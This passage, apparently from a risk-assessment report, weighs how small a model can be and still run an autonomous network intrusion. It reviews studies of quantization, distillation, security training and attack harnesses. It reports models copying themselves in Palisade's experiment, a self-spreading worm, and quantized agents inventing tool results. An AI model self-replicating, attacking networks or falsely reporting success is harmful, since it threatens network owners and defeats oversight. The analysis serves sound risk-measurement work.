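The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been stricter, counting any episode with too many failed calls as lost. The 4-bit model trailed by 1.3 percentage points with ten errors allowed, 7.5 points with five, and 16.7 points with two. The researchers projected these gaps from finished episodes rather than rerunning the test with a lower limit. In the other nine pairs, the stricter limit revealed almost no hidden gap.

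In the only other pair with a significant rise in errors, Qwen-3.5-27B made more calls to unavailable tools at 4 bits, but these were still only about 1% of its calls. Quantization doesn't always make an existing problem much worse. Gemma-4-26B-A4B started with nearly the same error rate as the larger Gemma, but its rate rose by less than four points. At 8 bits, no pair's score or error rate got significantly worse.

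Quantization didn't harm Qwen-3.6-27B's performance on the telephone company's tasks, and the same model copied itself in Palisade's experiment, which is some evidence that a 4-bit version could still carry out the attack. But the model succeeded at 96% of the telephone company's tasks and rarely called the wrong tool, so it made few mistakes that quantization could multiply. In Palisade's test, it failed in two thirds of the runs where it didn't refuse. If the explanation about nearly tied scores is right, quantization could hurt the model more on a task it finds that hard.

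### Programming and software crashes

Writing commands is closer to programming than to customer service. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 115 competition problems, three times each. The models could run their programs up to five times per problem before answering. The study compared the models at 16 bits with versions rounded to 4 bits by two different methods.

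The researchers found no statistically significant loss of accuracy from quantization for any model, but the models solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a real loss. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 48 of its 345 attempts at 16 bits and 37 with one of the 4-bit methods, nearly a quarter fewer. That difference narrowly missed significance when the researchers accounted for the repeated problems.

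One 4-bit quantization method made the 7-billion-parameter model dependent on feedback from running code. At 16 bits, the model solved 27 problems, 17 without running any code and 10 with the help of test runs. After quantization it solved 25, all with the help of test runs. In an intrusion, a model gets feedback by running commands on the target, so each test is also a real action.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to security work. The agents received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that made the program crash. This isn't an intrusion, because a crash doesn't give anyone control of a computer, but the agent does have to turn knowledge of a flaw into an input that triggers it. Each version of each model had 30 runs. The table shows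 how many runs succeeded and how much memory the parameters need.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 (54 GB) | 17 (27 GB) | 19 (14 GB) |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 14 (70 GB) | 18 (35 GB) | 15 (18 GB) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 (54 GB) | 21 (27 GB) | not tested |

The results show no sign of a loss, but with only 30 runs per version, even a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Palisade's experiment also included Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

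The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B also had equal totals, with 21 successes each in 30 runs, but they did well on different tasks. On the four hardest tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the 16-bit version in 4, partly because the 8-bit version was faster. It wrote 41.5 tokens a second against 23.3, and each run had a limit of two hours. On the six easier tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded in 13 of 18 runs and the 16-bit version in 17, partly because the 8-bit version started programs that never finished and then got stuck waiting for them. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that quantization disrupts careful working habits before it disrupts reasoning about the flaw, but this is only a hypothesis based on a handful of runs.

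### Below 4 bits

Many models that perform well at 4 bits perform far worse at 2. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) measured the precision at which this drop occurs in three Polish-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The models had to answer requests in Polish by calling tools with English names, such as one that looks up a city's weather. The table shows the share of 67 tasks that each model completed.

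| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 81% | 84% | 75% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| PLLuM 8B | 19% | 18% | 10% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

All three models performed much worse at 2 bits than at 3, although they differed greatly in ability. Prejzner advises never running these models as agents below 3 bits. The study has no 16-bit results, so it can't show whether the models had already lost some ability at 8 bits.

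The 11-billion-parameter model did worse at 4 bits than at 3, and Prejzner has no explanation. The dip was no longer statistically significant after corrections for near-duplicate tasks and for the number of comparisons. Randomness in the model's choice of words could also produce large differences. In three runs with some randomness, the same 8-bit model completed 49, 48 and 8 tasks.

The models also failed in different ways at 2 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model usually kept working for several steps before failing. The 11-billion-parameter model often invented a result immediately, without calling any tool. In an intrusion, an agent that did this might report that it had taken over a machine it had never accessed.

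Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, can have the opposite problem. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 mathematics questions. It attributes 19 of the full-precision model's errors to overthinking, where the model writes doubts about a correct line of reasoning or abandons it. One 3-bit method raised that number to 139. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that at 2 bits even a 32-billion-parameter model often repeats itself without settling on an answer. This might help explain why the 4-bit models that Nordio and Lotto had to drop reasoned endlessly.

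A newer result shows that a model can be quantized below 3 bits per parameter without solving fewer agent tasks. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls on average. The full-precision model solved 44 tasks. The paper's quantized versions at 3.0 and 2.5 bits solved 47 and 46, and its 2.0-bit version solved 33. The 2.5-bit version takes up 8.4 GB.

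Other quantized versions of the same model did much worse at these sizes. In results Kim takes from the software company Unsloth, versions at or below 3 bits solved between 24% and 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the full-precision model. One 3-bit version solved 63% as many but scored 96.9% on a short mathematics exam, less than a percentage point below the full-precision model, so the exam did not reveal most of the damage.

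The two sets of DeepSWE results come from different harnesses, so the comparison between versions isn't exact. But even within Unsloth's results, one version at 2.85 bits solved three times as many tasks as another at 2.91. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a heavily quantized agent will work. Kim tested only one model, and nobody has shown that the new method preserves the skills an intrusion needs.

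### Long contexts and planning

An agent that has been working for hours may need a detail it read tens of thousands of tokens earlier. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks that included finding facts hidden in long texts. Rounding to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. The three 4-bit methods lowered scores by between 1.8 and 6.9 points across all tasks, and the drop on fact-finding tasks grew with the length of the text.

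Individual models vary very widely around these averages. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a task of searching texts in 26 languages, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B gained slightly. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. The median context in the DeepSWE tasks was 92,000 tokens, and the 4-bit versions that Kim cites solved at least 90% as many tasks as the original.

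In 2025, Dong and colleagues compared several agent skills and found that rounding to 4 bits lowered performance by only 1–3% on planning a sequence of steps and calling tools. On more realistic tasks, including text adventures and simulated science experiments, performance fell by 10–15%. A quantized model could therefore still write a good plan but be less able to carry it out. Small models already struggle to carry out their plans in security tests, so quantization may make their main problem worse.

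Quantization also harmed small models more than large ones. On tasks that needed detailed language understanding and complex reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter model lost up to half its performance at 4 bits, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family lost almost nothing. The harm was also greater when a model had to answer in JSON, a strict data format, than when it could answer in plain text. Many harnesses require tool calls in JSON, and a call with a misplaced bracket may not run.

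Rounding the parameters does not shrink the stored context. Developers can round the context as well, but this introduces more errors. *STEPQuant* (2026) studied these errors in the fixed-size memory that some layers of newer Qwen models use instead of a growing cache. A single rounding error mostly faded, but simple 6-bit rounding at every token made Qwen3.8-27B's predictions steadily worse over about 64,000 tokens. A better rounding method made the decline about 300 times slower.

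*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in much smaller models, where the damage from simple rounding grew between 256 and 1,024 tokens. A quantized context that works in a short test may therefore fail in a long one.

### How small losses add up

A mistake in a model's output becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. *Mix-Quant* (2026) argues that this makes rounding more harmful when a model is writing than when it is reading, and that the risk is greatest in long agent runs.

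If an attack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 61% of its attacks (0.99⁵⁰). If quantization lowered its reliability to 98% per step, it would complete only 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

Agents complete many more attacks if they can correct their mistakes. If the two models corrected half of theirs, they would complete 78% and 61% of their attacks. If they could retry every failed step once, with the same chance of success as before, they would complete 99.5% and 98%, and the difference between them would almost disappear. The ten-error limit hid the damage to Gemma-4-31B in this way, by leaving it room to recover from mistakes.

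Real agents do worse than that last calculation suggests, because they tend to repeat the mistake they just made. In the crash experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, 31% of the runs whose first attempt failed succeeded later. The rate was between 20% and 40% for every version they tested, quantized or not. Agents that recovered usually did so quickly, and from the third attempt onward each try had only about a 3% chance of working.

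Quantization could also affect how well agents recover from tool failures. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) made tools fail temporarily and compared how often 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models recovered. Neither precision was consistently better. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 7B recovered 35 points more often than the 4-bit version with one set of instructions and 50 points less often with another. The scoring rules could also reverse the result. With one set of instructions, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B led by 28 points under lenient scoring but trailed by 15 under strict rules about answer format.

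*Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports much more harm from rounding to 8 bits than the other papers do. Rounding sharply reduced its agent's success and made the agent retry 3.5 times as often, so it took longer overall even though each step was faster. Jang, Mekala and García-Carrasco and their colleagues, by contrast, all found 8 bits close to harmless. The paper's 8-bit model rounds its temporary working values as well as its parameters, which may account for some of the difference. But so do some of the 8-bit models in the other studies, so the result looks like an exception.

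### Whether an intrusion is forgiving

The laboratory networks in the intrusion experiments penalized failure very little. The Toronto worm could keep retrying, effectively without limit, so any damage quantization did to its model would have been hard to see in the final count of captured machines.

On a defended network, some mistakes can make the rest of an attack harder. A failed login can leave a record, and several in a row can lock the account. A faulty attack can crash the service it was meant to take over, which closes that way in and may lead an administrator to investigate. Jang and colleagues say of agents in general that failures that didn't change the result of a test can decide the outcome where error limits are strict or actions are irreversible.

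Some mistakes do little harm, even on a defended network. A command that fails on the attacker's own computer wastes only time, and a mistyped file name on a machine the agent already controls may attract no attention. An intrusion therefore probably falls between the ten-error and two-error versions of the customer-service test, depending on the target and on which steps go wrong, but no experiment has measured where.

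If this is right, a 4-bit agent could match the full-precision one in a laboratory and still do worse against a real company. It would produce more failed actions per success, giving defenders more chances to notice it.

### How far to trust a 4-bit memory figure

The figure is roughly right for memory but slightly too low. Mehboob and colleagues produced 4-bit files about 3.4 times smaller than the 16-bit ones, not four times, and *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) cites an earlier finding of a similar saving, about 70%.

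It is less certain that the attack would still work. Going from 16 bits to 8, which halves the memory figure, seems safe because almost every study found little or no loss. The evidence suggests that a 4-bit version of a recent model with around 27 billion parameters could usually do what the original did, though perhaps less often. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model copied itself often enough that its success rate could fall considerably before reaching zero. The newer 35-billion-parameter model made only four copies, so a much smaller drop could take its rate to zero.

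The memory a model needs at 4 bits is therefore a better estimate of what it takes to succeed at least occasionally than of what it takes to match the published success rate. Below 4 bits, estimating the memory needed for even occasional success requires testing the specific quantized version on a long task, because versions of nearly the same size can perform very differently.

The figure is least reliable for the smallest models, which tend to lose the most ability when quantized and often barely succeed even before that. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hortea and colleagues tested would take up only 0.75 GB at 4 bits. But at full precision, without a human plan, it wrote a working backdoor once in 100 tries, and even a slight loss could reduce its success rate to zero.

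## What distillation and specialised training give a small model

Training can add to a model's abilities, whereas quantization can at best preserve them. Developers can distil a larger model's skills into a small one or train the small model further in a single field such as security, and they often quantize the result. Extra training made Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, far better at attacking a simulated network. It is less clear how far such gains carry over to systems the training didn't cover.

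### Copying a larger model's steps

In distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns to predict what the larger one (the teacher) wrote. When the teacher is an agent, its outputs include the commands it ran, each chosen in response to what the computer had returned so far. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the student learns which action to take in each situation the teacher met. It can learn a lot this way, including how to call a tool correctly or when to check a result. The teacher can be a closed model, because the student needs only its outputs.

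But a capable teacher rarely makes mistakes, so its successful runs contain few examples of recovering from them. Luo and colleagues point out that keeping only the successful runs without mistakes can remove even those few examples. When the student makes a mistake, it may see a result that its teacher never had to handle, which makes another mistake more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such errors compound, as each one takes the learner further from the situations in which it was accurate.

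This makes long tasks disproportionately hard. If a student has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it gets about 11 steps wrong on average in a 50-step task, but about 37 in a 100-step one.

The situations that student models get into are often recoverable. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) let the teacher take over at points where the student's choices differed most from the teacher's. In every test environment, the teacher finished the task from those points more often than the student did. But in a common form of distillation, the teacher only scores each word the student writes, and those scores don't show the student how the teacher would have finished.

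### How close students come to their teachers

The distillation results closest to hacking come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2. All the models in the table used the same harness.

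| Model | Parameters | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 8 billion | 11.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, distilled | 32 billion | 24.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (the teacher) | 685 billion | 39.3% |

The distilled 8-billion-parameter model did much better than an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary model 15 times its size. But the smaller model reached only 30% of their teacher's score, and the larger one only 62%.

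Size mattered more after distillation than before. The Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters were less than one percentage point apart before training and 12.5 points apart afterwards, so testing only the original models would have made the smaller one look almost as good. More training of the same general kind seems to bring limited gains. Another team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on over 30 times as many examples, and it scored 27.4%.

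The stronger teacher produced weaker students. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on the benchmark, but in a comparison on matched tasks its two students scored 5.6% and 15.5%, while DeepSeek's scored 10.5% and 20.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how much of its working each teacher showed. Claude usually finished in about four turns, while DeepSeek took about seven and more often inspected files before changing them. A student trained on Claude's short solutions probably learns the actions without the understanding that made them safe.

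The researchers also checked whether DeepSeek's students had simply seen more mistakes and recoveries. Students trained on DeepSeek's longest successful runs, which contained more errors, did slightly worse than those trained on its shortest. So although clean examples leave out recovery, adding examples of recovery doesn't necessarily teach students to recover.

Studies of tool use report smaller gaps between student and teacher. According to *MENTOR* (2025), students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters came closer to a 235-billion-parameter teacher, even on unfamiliar kinds of task, when their training did not require them to copy the teacher's exact steps. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) reports that small students that learned to use tools could match or beat models of the next size up that had learned only from written reasoning.

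Planning in unfamiliar settings is harder to teach through distillation. *AgentDistill* (2025) reports that student models trained to imitate a teacher's steps often struggle to plan and act in new environments. Its method avoids the problem by giving the small model tools that the teacher built, with no further training. With those tools, small models performed about as well as systems using GPT-4o on biomedical and mathematical tests, although the models themselves had not improved.

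### Reasoning scores and agent tasks

Developers often cite scores on mathematics or science exams when they present small models. An exam question is short and nothing changes in response to the model's answer, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would do in a long task.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers trained to reason using only mathematics problems. It beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on most of the general tests they ran, but the mathematics training did not improve its tool use. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) found a similar mismatch within mathematics. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored similarly on ordinary problems but differed considerably in the skills an agent needs, and GLM-4.7 did very well on the problems but poorly on those skills.

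How a model is trained also affects whether its skills carry over to other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Models that had learned by imitating worked solutions often failed to improve at anything else, while those that had learned by trial and error usually improved at other tasks too. However, rStar2-Agent learned by trial and error and got no better at using tools.

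### A security-trained model with 32 billion parameters

*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known result for a security-trained model of this size. It reports that Qwen3-32B, after training for penetration testing, completed 79.17% of sub-tasks on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 vulnerable targets. A sub-task is one stage of an attack, such as identifying the services a machine runs.

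| Model | Sub-tasks completed in at least one of five runs | Sub-tasks completed, average of five runs | Targets compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security-trained | 79.2% | 60.9% | 24 of 33 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 52.4% | 23.0% | 10 of 33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.0% | 49.9% | 10 of 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.5% | 44.3% | 6 of 33 |

A sub-task counts towards the 79.17% if the agent completed it in any of five runs. If the agent found a flaw in the first run and exploited it only in the fourth, both sub-tasks count. The average over all the runs is 60.9%.

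Even a sub-task rate from a single run would be weaker evidence than finished attacks, because scanning a machine counts the same as breaking into it, and an attack that completes nine stages out of ten may still achieve nothing. Llama 3.1 405B completed far more sub-tasks than the original Qwen3-32B, yet each compromised 10 targets. The rates of 69% and 60% for the two Llama models, which come from earlier work by Kong and colleagues, also refer to sub-tasks. The counts behind the percentages imply 210 sub-tasks for the Llama models and 317 for the Qwen ones, so the trained model's ten-point lead over Llama 3.1 405B doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison.

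The rise from 10 to 24 compromised targets is much better evidence that the training helped, and is too large to explain by chance. But 11 of the 14 extra targets were teaching exercises. On the 11 targets with real published flaws, the model's successes rose from three to six, which could easily be luck. The agents also received partial information about their targets, and Phung and colleagues credit some of the improvement to software that looked up attack knowledge.

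In a second test, the trained model did better than the original on all six public practice machines. With the lookup software, it completed all the sub-tasks on two of them in its best run. The training had drawn on the collection those machines came from, and the researchers warn that the gains may partly reflect the training material rather than better reasoning. Neither test had active defences or measured whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

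### What 8 GPU-hours bought

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, report that 8 hours on one data-centre GPU, costing less than $36, could improve a 32-billion-parameter model's hacking performance by more than 40%. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, started from a 58% success rate on 36 capture-the-flag tasks. The 40% is relative to that baseline, so the improved rate is at least

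0.58 × 1.4 = 0.81,

or about 29 tasks instead of 21. The tasks come from picoCTF, as Nordio and Lotto's did.

Most of that improvement came from letting the agent retry failed tasks, not from training. The headline figure compares a baseline of one attempt per task with a result that allowed up to 15 rounds, with the model revising the agent's instructions after each failure.

The researchers also retrained the model on its own successful attempts, and it did better on other tasks from the same benchmark. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries. They didn't test the retrained model on a different benchmark, so the result shows improvement only on similar kinds of task.

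Wei and colleagues point out that retrying works best on targets an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program. On a live network, earlier attempts usually have lasting effects.

Guan and colleagues cite the 40% figure as evidence that smaller models can close the capability gap. That evidence is weak because the study compared the model only with itself, so it doesn't show that the model caught up with a larger one. It does show that testing a model with a single attempt can badly underestimate what it can do.

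### OpenAI's more reassuring result

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing could make gpt-oss-120b. They trained the model with OpenAI's own best methods and concluded that this had only a small effect on its hacking ability.

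The security-trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored below o3, one of OpenAI's most capable released models at the time, which the company had already judged below its "High" threshold. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss-120b nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute this to how the model failed. It rarely lacked specific security knowledge, and more often misjudged how long a command would take, had trouble with its tools or abandoned a promising approach too soon. These are general agent weaknesses, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent before adding the security training. Refusals didn't limit its performance either, because the original model never refused these tasks.

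The team also tried a form of distillation, training the model on successful runs from a predecessor of o3, but saw no improvement. None of the extra methods they tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching a program for flaws on their own computer, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

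The comparison with o3 is now dated because open models completed attacks on simulated networks in 2026. The finding that security training added little doesn't depend on that comparison.

### The Toronto objection

Guan and colleagues object that the OpenAI study looked for the worst case mainly through specialised training, which their worm didn't need. They think a model that fits on one GPU already makes good enough decisions and mainly needs information, such as the exact form a command must take. A harness can supply that information while the model works. If they are right, OpenAI put most of its effort into specialised training, which mattered less than supplying information.

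The objection identifies a real gap. Wallace and colleagues listed their simple harness as a limitation and cited earlier work in which more elaborate harnesses had improved results. But the worm doesn't show that their measurements were wrong, because it used a different model, attacked a network where every machine was vulnerable, and could keep trying for seven days. OpenAI's threshold also requires a significant increase in the risk of severe harm, which is a higher bar than taking over undefended laboratory machines.

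OpenAI found that training added little, and the Toronto team found that it wasn't necessary. The two teams disagree, though, about whether a test that focuses on training can reassure anyone.

### Whether training lowers the minimum size

This evidence may mean that specialised training lets a smaller model do what previously took a larger one. The Terminal-Bench results support this most clearly, because the distilled models matched or beat much larger ones using the same harness. The xOffense result suggests the same for hacking, since a trained 32-billion-parameter model compromised more than twice as many targets as one with 405 billion, although the two models used different harnesses.

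The other reading is that training mainly improves performance on tasks like those the model was trained on. This fits the findings that some student models have difficulty planning in new environments and that mathematics training left tool use unchanged. It fits OpenAI's result less well, because a model trained on capture-the-flag tasks barely improved even on harder tasks of the same kind. That result suggests that training sometimes helps very little.

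The models' starting points may explain why security training helped xOffense's model a lot and OpenAI's only a little. On Terminal-Bench, the original Qwen3-32B completed 3.4% of tasks, while gpt-oss-120b completed 18.7%. Security training may have given the Qwen model general agent skills that OpenAI's model already had. If so, it lowers the minimum size less for newer models that already have those skills. This is a guess based on two models, and no published experiment has tested it.

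Getting better at familiar tasks could still help an attacker a great deal, because most real attacks exploit known flaws and bad settings, which a model can practise on. Practice might also help the model avoid the badly written attack code that caused most of the worm's failed takeovers, though nobody has measured this.

There is less reason to expect the minimum to fall to around 8 billion parameters. The distilled model of that size still failed almost nine in ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The University of Virginia team's 8-billion-parameter model got into only two services despite its security training.

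## How the harness and the year of release change the minimum

Each test of a small model used a single harness and a model from a single year. A 27-billion-parameter model that broke into a particular server in 2026 could do so again with the same software, so a success remains valid. Failures are weaker evidence about the future, because the same model might succeed with a better harness, and a newer model of the same size might succeed with the old one. The size of the smallest model known to have completed a task is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum.

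### When ordinary software carries out the steps

Incalmo, a security-testing system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, provides the best evidence that the harness can matter more than the model. The model chooses a general next step, such as scanning a network, and ordinary software turns it into commands and runs them.

*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared Incalmo with the best of the earlier systems it tested, in which the model writes its own commands. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at attacking each of 40 simulated networks, all of which contained valuable data or machines.

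| Result | Incalmo | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one valuable item in at least one attempt | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| Reached at least one in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half of the items across the five attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Reached all of them across the five attempts | 9 | 0 |

Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from the harness. The headline figure of 37 is based on the most generous measure, and the networks had no defenders.

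An earlier version of the paper tested smaller models on ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the small models (Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash) reached every goal on five of the networks. Larger models without Incalmo never reached every goal on a network, and their best result was 11 of 25 files on one network. In the later version, ten models of various sizes each reached at least one valuable item on six to nine of ten networks. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo's design matters more than model size.

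That conclusion doesn't give a minimum parameter count, because the three models are small by their makers' standards but their sizes are unpublished. The researchers also tried open-weight models, but got meaningful results only from closed ones. Incalmo shows that a harness can narrow the gap between models, but not that the harness would work with an open model of 8 or 27 billion parameters.

Another test shows that Claude Sonnet 3.5 relied on the software for much of the work. The researchers had the model carry out all the steps as well as plan them, and it failed on all three networks they tried. It succeeded on all three when it took over only the step of moving between machines and the software carried out the rest. The model had at most ten exchanges for each step, which may have made the test harder than necessary.

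Anthropic says one stage of an Incalmo attack has "no pattern recognition or domain knowledge required from the model". It also acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these test networks in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. Better models can reduce the need for such tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later used only standard software and succeeded on a minority of the networks.

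### What a plain coding agent can do

New specialised hacking systems often use a newer model than earlier systems did, which makes it hard to tell whether the software or the model improved the score. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They ran ordinary coding agents, with no added security software, on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 vulnerable web applications. They compared the score of the best agent, OpenAI's Codex, with the published scores of two specialised systems that used the same or nearly the same model.

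| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Codex, solved in either run | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | no matched comparison |

The specialised systems beat Codex by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex added 25 points, so a better model helped much more than specialised software on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 tasks within GPT-5's limit.

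Dhakal and colleagues don't dismiss specialised software. MAPTA cost less per task than Codex with the same model, and Codex needed two runs to beat either specialised system. Codex did worse when given security instructions, so any benefit from the specialised systems probably came from more than good instructions.

The comparison is only approximate because the researchers didn't rerun the specialised systems, budgets differed, and about 40 of the targets needed repairs before they would run. The results also show that the choice of general harness can make a large difference. With GPT-5, two other coding agents averaged 53.4% and 50.0%, so Codex's lead over each of them was larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex. Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5.

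The two studies can both be right. Each XBOW task involves one web application and can often be solved by writing and running short programs, which coding agents already do well. The Incalmo tests involved whole networks and mostly older models. Neither study measured how much a harness helps a small open-weight model, which has more to gain from help but may be less able to use it.

### What the parameter count leaves out

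If the software does enough of the work, the minimum model size falls to zero, but the attack is then automated rather than autonomous, as WannaCry's was. Many systems fall between WannaCry and an agent that works out every command for itself. People have already made some of the decisions in those systems, and the model's parameter count doesn't measure that work.

Dhakal and colleagues measure the harness's contribution by subtraction:

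harness's contribution = score of the full system − score of the same model in a plain agent.

The model's contribution needs a different comparison:

model's contribution = score of the full system − score of the same software without a model.

The University of Virginia's test of an 8-billion-parameter model did not include the second comparison, so the controller might have got into the same two services without the model. This comparison matters most for the smallest models, because their harnesses often carry out the largest share of the attack.

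The model and the software may each achieve little alone, so their separate contributions don't have to add up to the full score. In the comparison with Sonnet 4, Incalmo raised the number of successes from 3 networks to 37, but this doesn't mean the software could have captured 34 networks without a model.

Whether an attack succeeded because of the model or the harness matters little to someone defending a network, but it matters a great deal for a claim about the smallest model. "An 8-billion-parameter model broke in" could mean that the model worked out an attack, or that it picked the obvious option from a list a programmer had prepared. Only the first would be much evidence of how the model would do against an unfamiliar target.

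### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The security company AISLE has argued that small models can already do much of what the largest ones do. AISLE runs its own system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested small and cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Claude Mythos could do. In one test, all eight models spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort describes one of them, gpt-oss-20b, as having only 3.6 billion active parameters, but it has about 21 billion in total. Another, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion.

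The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in another operating system. The open model gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, while Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the first flaw correctly, labelled the code safe. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged" frontier and concludes that no single model is best at security.

Fort reports that small models did better than large ones on a third test, where the correct answer was that some suspicious-looking code was safe. In the full results, however, several small models failed, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 4 31B, while large models such as DeepSeek R1 got it right. The test was also a single short example, so it can't establish a trend.

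The main objection is that AISLE showed the models the function that contained the flaw, often with hints about what to consider, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws in large programs. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search before asking the model, but AISLE didn't test that step here.

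The other problem is false alarms. A model that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

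False alarms become a serious problem when a model has to search a whole program. Suppose one function in 100 has a serious flaw, and the model flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones. It would raise about 67 alarms for every real flaw. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than just-repaired code, but even a much lower rate would leave most of the reports wrong.

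Fort says these errors show why the surrounding system matters. That is reasonable, and AISLE has found real flaws in widely used software. But its production system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small ones are enough. The tests also gave the models no tools and didn't ask them to carry out an attack. They show that some small models can recognise a flaw when pointed to it, but small models in the intrusion experiments usually failed for reasons other than missing a flaw.

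### How long consumer hardware lags behind

A minimum may also not last because newer models do more with the same number of parameters. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that consumer hardware trails the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Its list of research on open-weight models, *Open-weight models*, included no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026.

The range covers four measures. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond (a difficult science exam), 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broader exam), 6.3 on an index that combines several tests, and 12.4 on users' ratings of chatbots. Epoch AI assumed that each model ran at 4 bits with a context of about 8,000 tokens. An agent that needed a much longer context might have to use a smaller model on the same graphics card, which would probably lengthen the lag.

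Epoch AI's data also show why a single test can exaggerate how much small models have improved.

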